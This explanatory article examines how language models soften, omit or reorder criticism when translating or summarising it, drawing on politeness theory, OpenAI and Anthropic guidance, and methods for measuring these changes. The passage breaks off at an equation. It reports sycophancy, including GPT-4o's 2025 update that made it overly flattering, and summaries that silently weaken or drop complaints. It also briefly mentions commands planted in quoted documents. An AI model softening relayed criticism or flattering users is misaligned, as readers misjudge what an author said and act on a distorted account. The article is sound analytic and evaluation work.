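# How language models soften or omit criticism when they translate, summarise or pass it on

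## What relaying criticism involves and how it can be changed

Relaying criticism means passing on a negative judgement that somebody else made. People have long relied on interpreters, secretaries and mutual friends to do this, and they now also use language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A user may ask a model to translate a harsh letter, summarise six reviews, or tell a contractor that the work was poor. The model can change the criticism in the process, and the reader often has no way of noticing.

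An invented example shows how this happens. A senior analyst reads a colleague's report and writes:

> The methods section is careless. Two of the five figures contradict the text. I would not have let this go to a client. The introduction is clear. Redo the statistics before you send it again, and have someone competent check them.

The colleague asks a language model for a summary and gets this, also invented:

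> The introduction is clear. Some figures could be aligned with the text, the methods would benefit from more detail, and the statistics should be revisited.

Each clause of the summary corresponds to something in the original. But a colleague who read only the summary would spend an afternoon on touch-ups and send the report out again.

Much of the difference comes from softening, which keeps a criticism but makes it sound less severe or less certain. Figures that "contradict" the text become figures that "could be aligned" with it, "two of the five" becomes "some", and "redo" becomes "revisit". The change to the methods sentence goes further, because it replaces one fault, carelessness, with another, a lack of detail. Carelessness is a defect in how somebody did the work, and adding detail doesn't fix it.

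The summary also contains omissions, which are criticisms left out entirely. It drops the demand for a competent checker, the condition that the new statistics come before the next sending, and the remark about the client, which would show the colleague how seriously to take everything else. It shows restructuring too, a change in the order or emphasis of the content. The one piece of praise has moved from fourth place to first, while the complaint about methods, which opened the original, now comes after the figures. The praise is also the only sentence kept word for word. If "clear" had also become "adequate", the result would be closer to flattening, a shift of both praise and criticism towards a neutral tone.

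Lack of space does not explain any of this, because the following version is 25 words long, the same as the summary: "Careless methods, two of five figures contradicting the text, not fit for a client; clear introduction; redo the statistics and have someone competent check them."

A model can also depart from the task in more obvious ways. It may refuse to pass on the criticism, give tips on constructive feedback instead of a summary, or add its own commentary, such as "The tone is harsh, but the reviewer clearly wants you to succeed." This comment adds a judgment of the reviewer's manners and a guess about their motives. The user can discount such remarks if they are separate from the translation or summary, but if the model blends them in, they seem to be part of what the reviewer wrote.

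### Who takes part, and in which task

Any relay of criticism has an author, who wrote or spoke it, a target, whose work or conduct it concerns, and an asker, who gives the model the task. In the example, the asker is the target. The analyst could have been the asker instead, by telling an assistant to send the colleague these points. The colleague would then be a second party, meaning someone other than the asker who takes part in the exchange and whose feelings or standing an intermediary might protect. The asker could also be neither author nor target, such as a department head who wants a digest of the review before deciding who gets the next project.

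The task matters as much as the people involved. A translation has to include every sentence of the original, so a missing sentence is clearly an error. A summary has to leave things out, and people can disagree about which things. When a model delivers a message, the asker may give it only an instruction, such as "tell him the statistics won't do". The model then chooses the words, which the target will read as the asker's.

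### Face and the acts that threaten it

Researchers who study human conversation described most of these manoeuvres long before machines could perform them. Their central term is face, the self-image a person wants others to respect. Erving Goffman's *Interaction Ritual* (1967) defines it as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" through his line. A line is the pattern of words and acts by which someone conveys a view of the situation and of the people in it, including himself. By circulating a report, the colleague has taken the line of a person who can handle statistics. "Have someone competent check them" contradicts that line. Goffman, a sociologist, was writing mainly about face-to-face talk, but he thought most of his account also applied, in weaker form, to mediated contact, where people infer each other's line from written statements and work records.

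His ways of protecting another person's face resemble what the summary does. The considerate person leaves embarrassing facts unstated, as the summary does with the client. He slightly modifies his demands and appraisals, as the summary does with "revisited". He explains why nobody should take offence before he does something potentially offensive, much as the summary adds commentary about the reviewer's good intentions. He is also carefully ambiguous, so that the other's face "is preserved even if their welfare is not". Similarly, a colleague who is told that the statistics "should be revisited" keeps face but may still send wrong statistics to a client.

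Goffman cautioned that studying face-saving shows what code people follow but not why they follow it, since affection, pride and fear of a hostile reaction can all produce the same tactful remark. Similarly, a reader cannot tell from a tactful-looking summary why the model wrote it that way. Sycophancy, changing what is said to please the asker, is only one possible explanation.

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built a theory of polite speech on the concept of face. Their *Politeness* (1987) divides face into positive face, the wish for approval, and negative face, the wish to act without hindrance. An utterance that puts either at risk is a face-threatening act. In the standard example, repeated in Haugh and Kádár's *Understandings of Politeness* (2013), criticism threatens positive face and a request threatens negative face. In the analyst's note, "careless" threatens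 positive face, the order to "redo the statistics" threatens negative face, and the clause about a competent checker threatens both.

Sentences that threaten or raise face in more than one way may be rare in ordinary exchanges. Soubki, Choi and Rambow (2024), in *Examining Gender and Power on Wikipedia Through Face and Politeness*, labelled sentences from discussions between Wikipedia editors by the kind of face they threatened or raised. They gave each sentence only one label, partly because earlier researchers had found more than one such act in only 2% of their data. But those data came from conversations in which people tried to win donations for a charity, and a harsh review probably has more sentences that contain several threats.

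### From the bald statement to the hint

Brown and Levinson ranked the strategies for saying something unwelcome by how much they threaten the hearer's face. Dimitrova-Galaczi's *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness* illustrates the ranking with a request to wash the dishes. A speaker who goes "on record" makes their intent plain. The University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009) says that a speaker who goes "off record" "cannot be held to a particular intent".

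| Strategy, most threatening first | What it does | The analyst's demand in that form |
|---|---|---|
| Bald, on record | Makes the demand without cushioning | "Redo the statistics before you send it again." |
| On record, with positive politeness | Stresses solidarity with the hearer | "Let's get the statistics redone before this goes out again." |
| On record, with negative politeness | Stresses the hearer's freedom from imposition | "Sorry to ask, but could you redo the statistics before you send it again?" |
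| Off record | Hints | "I wonder how the statistics would look if somebody ran them afresh." |
| No act | Leaves the matter unsaid | (silence) |

All the on-record versions make the same demand with the same deadline, but they differ in courtesy. "The statistics should be revisited" does not belong in any of these rows because it is a weaker demand, which a person can meet just by looking at the statistics again. Politeness and severity can therefore change independently, and a relay that makes a demand more courteous has not necessarily softened it.

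When criticism is only hinted at, relaying it can start to lose the content itself. Goffman called hinted communication deniable. The sender ought not to act as if he had officially conveyed the message, and the recipient is entitled to act as if he never received it. This suits two people who know each other and the situation, but it suits a relay badly because the person reading a translated or summarised hint may lack the context that made it understandable.

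Omission corresponds to the bottom row, except that Brown and Levinson treat silence as the speaker's own choice. The analyst considered the report and chose to write that it should not have gone to a client. Leaving that sentence out of a summary overrides the analyst's choice. Soubki and colleagues stress that a threat to face lies in what the speaker intends to communicate, not in particular wording. This suggests a rough distinction between the two changes, in which softening alters how strongly the author's criticism comes across and omission removes the criticism.

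The author's choice of strategy also carries information. In Brown and Levinson's model, the weight of a face-threatening act is the sum of the social distance between the two people, their relative power and the size of the imposition, and speakers use more politeness for heavier acts. A colleague who receives an unsoftened order can therefore infer something about rank, familiarity or urgency, and a model that turns every imperative into "should be" removes that information. There is some evidence that people in authority soften their language less. Soubki and colleagues used software to rate the politeness of roughly 1.3 million sentences of Wikipedia discussion. It rated posts by administrators, who can block users and delete pages, as polite about 5% less often than posts by other editors, but did not rate them as impolite more often. The effect is small, and the ratings only approximate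 how readers would react.

### How far the theory travels

Researchers disagree about how much of this holds outside the West. Brown and Levinson (1978) based a universal model on three unrelated languages in *Universals in language usage*, the essay that became the core of their later book. They claimed only that "the bare bones of a notion of face" (quoted in Haugh and Kádár) were universal, and they expected each society to elaborate this notion. Critics doubt that even this basic notion is culturally neutral, because the theory seems to presuppose independent individuals who calculate what to say.

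Dimitrova-Galaczi collects the main objections. Sachiko Ide argued that Japanese speakers choose polite forms more by social convention than by strategy. Yoshiko Matsumoto pointed out that a Japanese speaker cannot even say that today is Saturday without choosing a form that marks the relationship to the listener. Nwoye, who worked on Igbo, proposed a kind of face that belongs to the group. Janney and Arndt, by contrast, held that the wants behind face are shared across cultures. Several writers take the middle position that every language mixes strategy with convention, in varying proportions.

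If Matsumoto is right, a model translating "The methods section is careless" into Japanese must choose a level of politeness that the English sentence does not specify, because Japanese has no neutral level. Some change of tone would then be unavoidable and would not by itself be evidence of softening.

Lacroix (2023) raises a further objection in *Two phenomena behind the terminology of face*, arguing that "losing face" covers two processes that the literature confuses. In one, people think less of someone because of that person's behaviour. In the other, somebody conveys disapproval to a person or restricts that person's freedom. When criticism is relayed, the first can happen without the second. For example, a department head who reads an accurate digest of the criticism may think less of the colleague it concerns, even if the colleague never hears a harsh word. A model that softens criticism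 might therefore "protect face" in either case, but it would be protecting different things.

Even people who share a culture may interpret the same remark differently. Haugh and Kádár discuss a scene from the film *The Social Network* in which Erica, breaking up with Mark, tells him they should just be friends. He takes the offer literally and declines, and she has to explain that she was being polite and does not intend to be his friend. Similarly, an experienced reader of reviews may know that "should be revisited" is office language for "redo", but a newcomer will not.

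### A softened relay and a softened opinion

Models also soften criticism when the opinion is supposedly their own, which researchers have tested more directly. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave models now at least a generation old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, short scenes in which a character comments on someone's performance, such as a piano piece. Each scene specified how good the performance was, from zero to three hearts, and whether the speaker wanted to be informative, kind or both. The models then picked from eight phrases such as "was bad" and "wasn't terrible". When the performance was poor and the only goal was to inform, people often chose "was bad", while models sometimes chose gentler wording. In a second experiment with open-ended answers, human judges preferred the models' feedback to feedback written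 by people in 66% of comparisons.

The models in those scenes had no earlier text to misreport, so the result applies to relayed criticism only by inference. The judges' preference applies even less well, because feedback can be pleasanter than what a person would have written and still be good, while making the analyst's note pleasanter makes it a worse record of what the analyst thinks.

When a model known for gentleness gives its own view of a report, the reader can give its praise less weight or ask it to be blunt. When the model relays someone else's criticism, the reader treats the text as evidence of what that person said, and cannot tell whether mild wording came from the author or the model. Often the reader cannot check the original either. People ask for a translation because they cannot read the original, and the recipient of a delivered message may never learn that an original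 existed. The colleague in the example could scroll up to the original. If the colleague does not, the report goes out with its old statistics, and the analyst, who gave a plain order, concludes that the colleague ignored it.

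## What a faithful version must keep

The summary was at fault because the analyst's colleague could not tell from it how bad the report was. Its brevity was acceptable, because the colleague had asked for a summary. A faithful version keeps what the author asserted, how severe the criticism was and who made it, as far as the task allows. What the task allows differs between a translation, a summary and a delivered message.

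### What each task requires

A translator has the least freedom. The translation has to keep every claim as strong as it was in the source, and it has to be rude where the author was rude, because the rudeness is part of what the reader needs to know. A supplier who writes "your people are idiots" is probably closer to cancelling the contract than one who writes "there have been misunderstandings". A buyer who reads only a polite translation of the insult will be slow to look for another supplier.

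Professional codes for court interpreters generally require them to render everything, including insults, and add nothing, because the court has to judge witnesses by what they said. Codes for medical interpreters tend to require similar completeness, though they often let the interpreter step openly out of the role to clear up a cultural misunderstanding. Interpreters do not always follow these codes. The codes best suit live conversation, where a confused listener can ask the speaker what he meant, and offer little help with condensing six reviews into a paragraph.

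Instructions for written translation vary more. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, compared the guidelines behind four collections of translated posts from social media and forums. In one collection, RoCS-MT, translators worked from tidied text, without the stretched words and shouted capitals. In the other three they carried these over. The makers of FooTweets, a set of tweets about the 2014 football World Cup, wanted it for research on sentiment and so took special care to preserve the feeling of each tweet. But in all four collections, translators replaced an open swear word with an equivalent swear word in the other language. (Nishimwe and colleagues had to infer some of the rules for two of the collections from the translations themselves.)

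In three of the four, translators spelled out swear words that the writer had disguised with an asterisk. Doing this when relaying criticism would wrongly make it harsher, since a writer who uses an asterisk has chosen to hold back a little.

Nishimwe and colleagues also define omission and censoring, two actions that none of the guidelines prescribe but that they expect from machines. Their examples of censoring include changing "fucked up" to "made a mistake" and a "boring" game to an "uninteresting" one, although hardly anybody would find "boring" offensive.

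Whether a faithful version must keep a complaint's emphasis depends on what the reader needs it for. Without its capitals, "I have asked THREE times" makes the same claim but loses some of its exasperation. A list of defects can omit the capitals, but a reader trying to guess whether the customer is about to leave needs them.

A summary may drop detail, but it must keep the overall verdict, the most serious points and the rough balance of praise and criticism. In the analyst's note, the verdict is the remark about the client. The most serious points are the careless methods and the statistics that need redoing, and the balance is one compliment to five criticisms. A one-sentence summary must keep the remark about the client, even if that means leaving out the compliment.

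When a summary covers comments from many people, a serious criticism can come from only one of them. Suppose one student out of two hundred reports that the lecturer missed four classes. A summary of common themes would leave this out, though a department head would want to know it. A faithful summary includes the complaint and the fact that only one student made it.

A delivered message must convey what the asker wanted to convey. If the asker dictated the words, the model should pass on those words. If the asker only gave an instruction, such as "tell him the statistics won't do", the model can choose any courteous wording, as long as the recipient learns that the statistics aren't good enough. If the asker says "tell him nicely", the model should be courteous without understating the fault. It also shouldn't add faults that the asker never mentioned.

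### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI last revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style but kept a firmer rule about objectivity. Users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular slant, but the model must not infer this merely from what it thinks they want to hear.

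In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes an example from the new text in which a user who once described themselves as a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. OpenAI marks as bad an answer that silently slants the news to match the user's politics. The same principle seems to apply to criticism. A person who uploads a hostile review of their own work would presumably like a kinder summary, but hasn't asked for one, so the model should summarise the review as it would for a stranger. This is an inference, because the example concerns political news and doesn't give the model anyone's writing to pass on.

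thezvi also quotes an OpenAI passage about a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model may raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it may not act on a guess about how the user will feel later. So a model that finds a complaint too harsh can ask whether the user really wants to send it in that form, and if the user says yes, it should leave the wording alone.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists a rule from the February 2025 version of the spec that models should comply with requests to transform restricted or sensitive content. 24 Канал's *ChatGPT станет другим* gives the example of texts about controlled substances, which a model could translate but not write from scratch. The rule permits translation but does not settle how abusive the translation of an abusive letter should be, and a model that makes the letter sound mildly irritated has still complied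 with the request to translate it.

The analyst who wrote the criticism also has a weak position under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and thezvi found this ranking fundamentally unchanged a year later. Quoted text has no authority by default. This is sensible, since otherwise anybody could take control of a model by planting commands in a document. But the analyst's note reaches the model only as quoted text. If it had ended with "pass this on word for word", the model would have had no duty to obey that line. The analyst has to rely on the user wanting an accurate account, or on OpenAI's general requirement that its models be honest.

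Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Model Spec is a written constitution for its model, Claude. thezvi says that OpenAI relies on rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. Anthropic wants Claude to be both honest and tactful, which is easy when Claude gives its own view of a report, because it can choose kind words for a judgement it stands behind. It is harder when both the judgement and the words are the analyst's. A person of good character might want to spare the colleague, or might think the colleague deserves to know exactly what the analyst wrote, so good character alone doesn't settle what Claude should do. thezvi regrets that OpenAI has taken "kindness" out of the Model Spec, but an instruction to be kind has drawbacks as well as benefits for a model translating harsh letters, because it could lead the model to soften them.

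None of these documents guarantees how a model will behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's admission that its current models do not fully reflect the new text. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI said that the Model Spec "explicitly discourages" such behaviour. OpenAI attributed this partly to training changes that rewarded the model for users' thumbs-up ratings.

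### Softening that somebody asked for

People sometimes ask for criticism to be softened. For example, an editor may want gentler wording before a review goes to a first-time author. Softening the criticism on request shouldn't count as failing to pass it on, but the result still needs to meet some standard.

Yang, Uhde and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary*, tested a cautious version of this. They asked 137 people to write a 250-word cover letter for a job creating social media content. A few days later, each person received 150 to 200 words of harsh feedback and revised the letter. GPT-4 wrote the feedback, and the researchers told it to be strict and harsh because they expected it to be as positive as possible otherwise. Just over half the participants also saw a 50-word summary below the feedback, in which GPT-4 put the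 criticism in a positive light. The researchers also gave each participant a randomly assigned score of 2 or 4 out of 5 for their letter.

People who saw the summary felt better about the feedback and thought it fairer (an average of 6.17 on a seven-point scale, against 5.45 without the summary). They also thought more highly of their own revisions, but two raters who did not know the study's purpose found no significant difference in the quality of the revised letters. Only the low score made people revise more. The summary made the criticism easier to accept without measurable harm to the work, at least when the full criticism appeared directly above it.

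The summary would have been a bad replacement for the reviewer's criticism. In Yang and colleagues' example, the reviewer tells an applicant that the crucial gap is a lack of direct experience in creating social media content. In the summary, this becomes "Don't forget to detail your experience with social media platforms", advice for somebody who has the experience but forgot to mention it. The summary also omits the charge that the applicant fundamentally misunderstands the job.

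The participants had not asked for a positive summary, and the researchers told them only at the end that AI had written it. For real peer review, Yang and colleagues suggest keeping the AI's text separate from the human review and labelling it clearly. In their experiment, a model also wrote the feedback being summarised, so there was no human reviewer whose meaning could be misrepresented.

A system at Texas A&M University leaves some criticism out on purpose. Chamberland, Carlisle and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching at Scale*, describe how the university's engineering college uses Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, to summarise students' comments about their teachers, which numbered 141,512 in the academic year 2023–2024. Software flags hate speech, personal attacks and harassment for administrators and keeps them out of the summaries. Instructors and the people who evaluate them can still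 read the original comments. When the college asked instructors whether the summaries were accurate, most said yes, and some found the wording blunt.

A department head loses little if a summary of student comments leaves out a slur, but a single comment can contain both an insult and a complaint. An invented example is "He's a clown who hasn't updated his slides since 2009". A filter that removes the whole comment also removes the complaint about the slides. It would be better to cut only the insult. The summary could also give the number of comments set aside, so that a reader who sees that there were eleven, for example, knows to check them.

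This kind of softening is legitimate if somebody asked for it, the reader knows about it and the reader can still get the original. How much each condition matters depends on who asked. An author who has a model tone down his own complaint is revising it. He adopts the new words, so the person he is complaining about has no claim to see the first draft. A novelist who asks for a gentle version of a savage review knows it has been softened and can read the original when she feels ready.

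Requests to soften criticism are more difficult when they come from a third person, such as a manager who has a customer's angry letter softened before giving it to the employee it concerns. Neither the customer nor the employee has agreed to the softening, and the employee will take the mild words for the customer's own. The manager should at least add a line saying that this is a softened summary and that the original letter is attached. If the employee cannot read the language of the letter, they also need a full translation.

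### Equal force in another language

All this assumes that a criticism can have the same force in two languages. One could object that it can't, because politeness norms differ. On this view, no translation is neutral, and people who complain about softening merely prefer the manners of the source language. Japanese gives the objection some support because it has no neutral level of politeness.

Literal translation does not reliably preserve the force of a criticism. A customer in a Spanish bar can order with "ponme un café", word for word "put me a coffee", without seeming rude, but "Give me a coffee" sounds brusque in English. A literal translation of a Spanish complaint full of such imperatives would make its author seem ruder than he was, which misleads the reader just as softening does. Literal translation can also make a message seem milder than it was. In Japanese business talk, "that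 would be a little difficult" often means no, but an English reader of the literal version may think the matter is still open.

Equal force is therefore a better test. The translation should strike its reader as the original would strike a native reader in the same position. Translation scholars call a close idea dynamic equivalence, and Nishimwe and colleagues cite Nida's 1969 work for the term. They use "transfer" for a similar operation, such as translating "LOL" into the French "MDR", short for "dying of laughter". The letters and the image change, but the tone stays about the same.

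Equal force is hard to verify. Anyone with a dictionary can check whether all five of the analyst's criticisms are there, but checking their force requires someone who knows both languages and how seniors write to juniors in each, and two such people may disagree. The standard also gives a translator who softens out of habit an excuse, because he can always claim that people put things more gently in the target language.

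A translator into Japanese can justify softening the tone of the criticism, but the translation must still make clear that two of the five figures contradict the text and that the statistics need redoing before the draft is sent out again. If the colleague reads a very polite version and still redoes the statistics first, the translator has kept the most important part. The translator can explain in a separate note that the original reads like an order from a senior to a junior.

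## Measuring softening, omission and reordering

A bilingual reader can check a single translated note by hand, but finding out whether a model habitually softens criticism requires measuring softening, omission and reordering separately across many letters. In the most dependable method, people split the source into individual criticisms, look for each one in the output, and rate how severe it is in both places. This is slow. Software is faster, but it usually measures something slightly different.

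### Preparing the test

The tester first needs sources with known criticisms. Letters written for the test are convenient because the tester knows every criticism in them and can change one at a time. Real reviews are messier but closer to what people paste into a chat window, so it makes sense to include both.

Each source should also contain praise that matches the criticism in amount and strength, as a control. If a model turns "careless" into "could be more careful" and "brilliant" into "good", it is weakening both praise and criticism. If it keeps "brilliant", it is softening only the criticism. Praise should come first in half of the letters, because summaries tend to draw more on the start of a text. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) reports this tendency in all four models tested on product reviews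 and news interviews.

The tester then splits each source into criticism units, each a single negative claim or demand. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) give rules for a similar job, adapted from the older Pyramid method. They write one unit for the main statement of a sentence and another for each further fact, repeating only as much of the sentence as the unit needs to make sense. Other people then decide whether each unit appears in a summary, and the score is the share of units they find. Liu and colleagues took their units from a reference summary that served as the ideal. For relayed criticism, the units should come from the source itself, because the relayed version is judged against the author's words.

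Yes-or-no questions make it easier for people to agree. Liu and colleagues' annotators reached about 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two earlier collections had reached 0.66 and 0.49. When people rated summaries directly against the article, their ratings closely followed what they liked in a summary regardless of the article. Under that method, a rater who likes courteous prose would probably rate softened criticism well.

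People can still disagree about how to split a text into units. "Redo the statistics before you send it again" could be one unit or two, since it contains both a demand and a deadline. Liu and colleagues point out that every summary is scored against the same list of units, so a debatable split should not favour one system over another. The split still changes the absolute figures, so the tester should publish the list.

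A model can help draft the list of key facts. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, had Gemini 3 Pro extract the key facts from 1,800 conversations and then review its own list. Facts that passed the review went straight into the final set, and human experts decided whether to keep the ones the model had rejected. This saves a lot of work but is risky for criticism, because a complaint that the model never listed would not reach a human. Somebody should read the source and add what is missing.

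Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the conversation supported each fact in the summary. A test of relayed criticism needs this check to catch faults that the author never mentioned, such as the "lack of detail" in the analyst's case, but it cannot replace the search for missing units. In their study, the conversations supported 96% of the facts in Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries, but the summaries contained only 70% of the key facts.

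### Rating severity and repeating the test

Raters next give each unit a severity score, once as it stands in the source and once as it stands in the output. A workable scale runs from 0 to 4:

- 0: no criticism
- 1: an optional improvement
- 2: a fault of moderate weight
- 3: a serious fault that somebody must fix
- 4: a judgement that the work or the person is not good enough

Raters should see the units in shuffled order, without knowing which come from the source, because a rater who expects models to soften criticism will tend to find softening. They should also see the same short description of the situation with every unit, since "revisit the figures" is more alarming the day before publication than in comments on a first draft.

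Blind rating is harder for translations, because raters can tell from the language which text is the original. Native speakers of each language can instead rate their own version on the same scale, which tests whether the two versions have equal force. The two groups may use the scale differently, so both should also rate some shared examples that bilingual readers have already judged equally severe in the two languages.

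The tester also records the position of every unit and repeats the test using several wordings of the request, running each one several times. Zhou and colleagues took one summary per conversation, with the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, set to zero. That makes a result easier to reproduce but doesn't show how much the answers vary at the settings people normally use. Extra runs do not replace extra letters, because twenty summaries of one complaint show only how the model handles that complaint.

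Small tests can easily miss real differences. Liu and colleagues note that human evaluations of summaries typically use 50 to 100 texts. When two systems differed by one or two points on a word-overlap score, a test with 100 texts had roughly a 20% chance of detecting the difference, and a test with 500 had roughly a 50% chance.

### Scoring the analyst's note

The analyst's note contains five criticism units. The severity scores below are illustrative, and another reader might differ by a point here or there.

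| Criticism in the source | Severity in source | Wording in the summary | Severity in summary | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The methods section is careless | 3 | "would benefit from more detail" | 1 | −2 |
| Two of the five figures contradict the text | 3 | "could be aligned with the text" | 2 | −1 |
| The report was not fit for a client | 4 | (absent) | 0 | omitted |
| The statistics need redoing before the next sending | 3 | "should be revisited" | 1 | −2 |
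| Someone competent must check them | 4 | (absent) | 0 | omitted |
| Total | 17 | | 4 | |

Criticism recall, the share of source units that appear in the output, is 3/5, or 0.60. The three retained units have a mean severity shift of (−2 − 1 − 2)/3, or −1.67. Surviving severity, the output's total severity divided by the source's, is 4/17, or 0.24.

Measured by recall alone, the summary kept most of the criticism, but less than a quarter of the severity remains. Recall counts a unit as fully retained even when "redo" has become "should be revisited", and it counts every missing unit equally, even though the summary dropped the two most severe ones. Weighting the units by severity corrects the equal counting but not the softening. The retained units carried 9 of the 17 severity points in the source, so weighted recall is 0.53, still more than twice the share of severity that remains.

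Of the 13 lost points, omission accounts for 8 and softening for 5. These sums treat the steps on the scale as equal, which they may not be, since two optional improvements don't add up to one moderate fault. Surviving severity is therefore a rough index, best for comparing outputs made from the same source.

A stricter rater might treat "more detail" as a different complaint from "careless" and count that unit as omitted. Recall would then fall to 2/5 (0.40) and surviving severity to 3/17 (0.18). But the mean shift would improve from −1.67 to −1.5, because the average would no longer include one of the most heavily softened units. A model could therefore appear to soften criticism less by omitting more of it, so the mean shift should always appear next to recall.

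The praise was preserved better than the criticism. Its recall is 1/1, it kept its strength, and it moved from fourth place to first. This looks like a softening of criticism alone rather than a flattening of both praise and criticism, although a single mild compliment is a weak control.

Kendall's tau can summarise how far the order changed. It is the number of pairs of retained items that kept their original order, minus the number that were reversed, divided by the total number of pairs. A tau of 1 means the order is unchanged, and −1 means it is fully reversed. The summary retains four items, including the praise, which make six pairs. Three pairs kept their order and three did not, so tau is 0. A low value isn't always a fault, so the tester has to check which items moved. A good summary of this note, for example, might well open with the remark about the client.

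Matching an output to positions in a long source takes more work. *Attention Flows* (2026) had two experts match sentences from summaries of four novels to the chapters they described. The experts' agreement was good, and the paper then tested whether models could do the same matching. Alessa and colleagues used a quicker measure. They cut the source into thirds and calculated how similar in meaning the summary was to each third. They counted a summary as biased towards the beginning if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05. This shows which part of the source a summary draws on, but shows little about the order of the summary itself. Moving a summary's only compliment from last place to first could leave the score almost unchanged.

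### Sentiment labels and scores

Hand scoring takes hours, so many studies use software that rates whether a text is positive or negative. Alessa and colleagues' framing-change fraction is a simple example. A model labels each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the fraction is the share of pairs in which the labels differ:

framing-change fraction = (pairs with different labels) / (all pairs)

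This fraction detects when a hostile review becomes a neutral summary, but it misses softening within a category. If the labelling model labelled both the analyst's note and its summary negative, the pair would count as unchanged, even though the summary lost three quarters of the severity. The fraction also doesn't show the direction of change, though Alessa and colleagues list each type of change separately, such as positive to neutral.

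A changed label does not always mean an unfaithful summary either. In one of their examples, a buyer praises a tablet at length, complains about its storage, and ends by saying he is returning it. GPT-4o-mini, the OpenAI model that assigned the labels, rated the review neutral and the summary negative. But the summary reports the return, which is the buyer's final verdict.

The labels contain errors too. On 500 product reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If GPT-4o-mini mislabelled 8% of sources and 8% of summaries independently, it would give different labels to about 15% of pairs in which nothing had changed (1 − 0.92² ≈ 0.15). Alessa and colleagues report different labels in 14.5% to 16% of product review pairs for three of their four models. Errors on a text and its summary probably often coincide, so there should be fewer false alarms than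 this, but the published figures don't show how many fewer.

A lower fraction also doesn't guarantee that a model handles criticism better. For one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method that lowered the fraction most on product reviews, from 14.5% to 13.6%, worked by making negative words less likely as the model wrote. Using it to relay complaints could improve the score while making the complaints milder.

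Numerical scores allow finer comparisons. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) measures flattening by sentiment variance, which is how widely the scores spread across a set of texts. If one review scores −0.8 and another +0.8, their variance is 0.64. If their summaries score −0.4 and +0.4, both have moved towards neutral and the variance falls to 0.16. But if only the negative review is softened, to −0.4, the variance still falls, to 0.36. A drop in variance therefore doesn't show whether both kinds of review were flattened or only one was softened, so the tester has to report positive and negative texts separately.

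Readers should also check whether a higher score means more or less neutral text. *Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026) states that lower variance means more neutral text. Krasitskii and colleagues write that summaries that reword the source lose the most variance, but their table gives those summaries the highest variance.

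Their second measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the spread of sentiment predictions for the source, P, with that for the summary, Q:

JSD = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart. Making a complaint harsher can produce the same value as making it milder, because D doesn't record the direction of the change in tone.

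Percentage changes in sentiment can mislead when the original scores are close to zero, since a move from 0.01 to 0.11 counts as +1,000%. *CLEAR* (2025) measured how far a model shifted the sentiment of arguments it rewrote, dividing each change by the original score. The average shift was +629%, although the median was −15% and the average score fell slightly. *CLEAR* concluded that the model tended to make texts more neutral. Plain differences on the original scale avoid the problem.

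Some measurement tools produce artefacts. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) used a model to tone down sensational news, then scored the results with a classifier that divides a total probability of 1 among six emotions. Anger fell from 0.34 to 0.24, and joy rose from 0.37 to at least 0.42, although nothing joyful had been added to the articles. The classifier had to reassign the probability taken from anger, and neutral wording was closer to joy than to the other emotions. Such a classifier could also score a calmer version of a complaint as happier.

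Counting emotional words can also give a different result from other measures. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), model edits to essays increased positive words by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%. Someone who counted only the negative words would conclude that the models had made the essays harsher.

All these tools fail to separate tone from content. In an invented example, "This bloody stapler is noisy" has angrier wording than "With great respect, I'm afraid the bridge design is unsafe," but the criticism of the bridge is more serious. If a model relaying these sentences cut "bloody" from the first and "unsafe" from the second, both could look equally neutral, though only the second would have lost its criticism.

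### Balance across many reviews

Researchers often ask whether summaries of several reviews treat the two sides equally, and one approach is to compare proportions. *Less Is More?* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) uses four such measures. One of them, second-order SPD, labels the sentences in a summary by opinion and compares each opinion's share with its share in the source. If we applied it to units in the analyst's note, the share of praise would rise from one in six (17%) in the note to one in four (25%) in the summary. That change is small, given that the summary lost most of the criticism's severity.

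Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, object to proportions for another reason. A good summary doesn't repeat a point that many reviews share, so if ten guests praise the view from a hotel, one sentence can represent all ten. Li and colleagues therefore measure how well a summary covers each review.

The method uses entailment: one text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. GPT-3.5 first splits the summary into simple sentences. A smaller model then estimates the probability that each review entails each sentence. For long reviews, it scores each 100-word chunk separately and keeps the highest probability. A review's coverage is its average probability across the summary's sentences.

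Let p be the average coverage of all the reviews and pₖ the average for one group k, such as the negative reviews. With K groups, the Equal Coverage score of a summary is:

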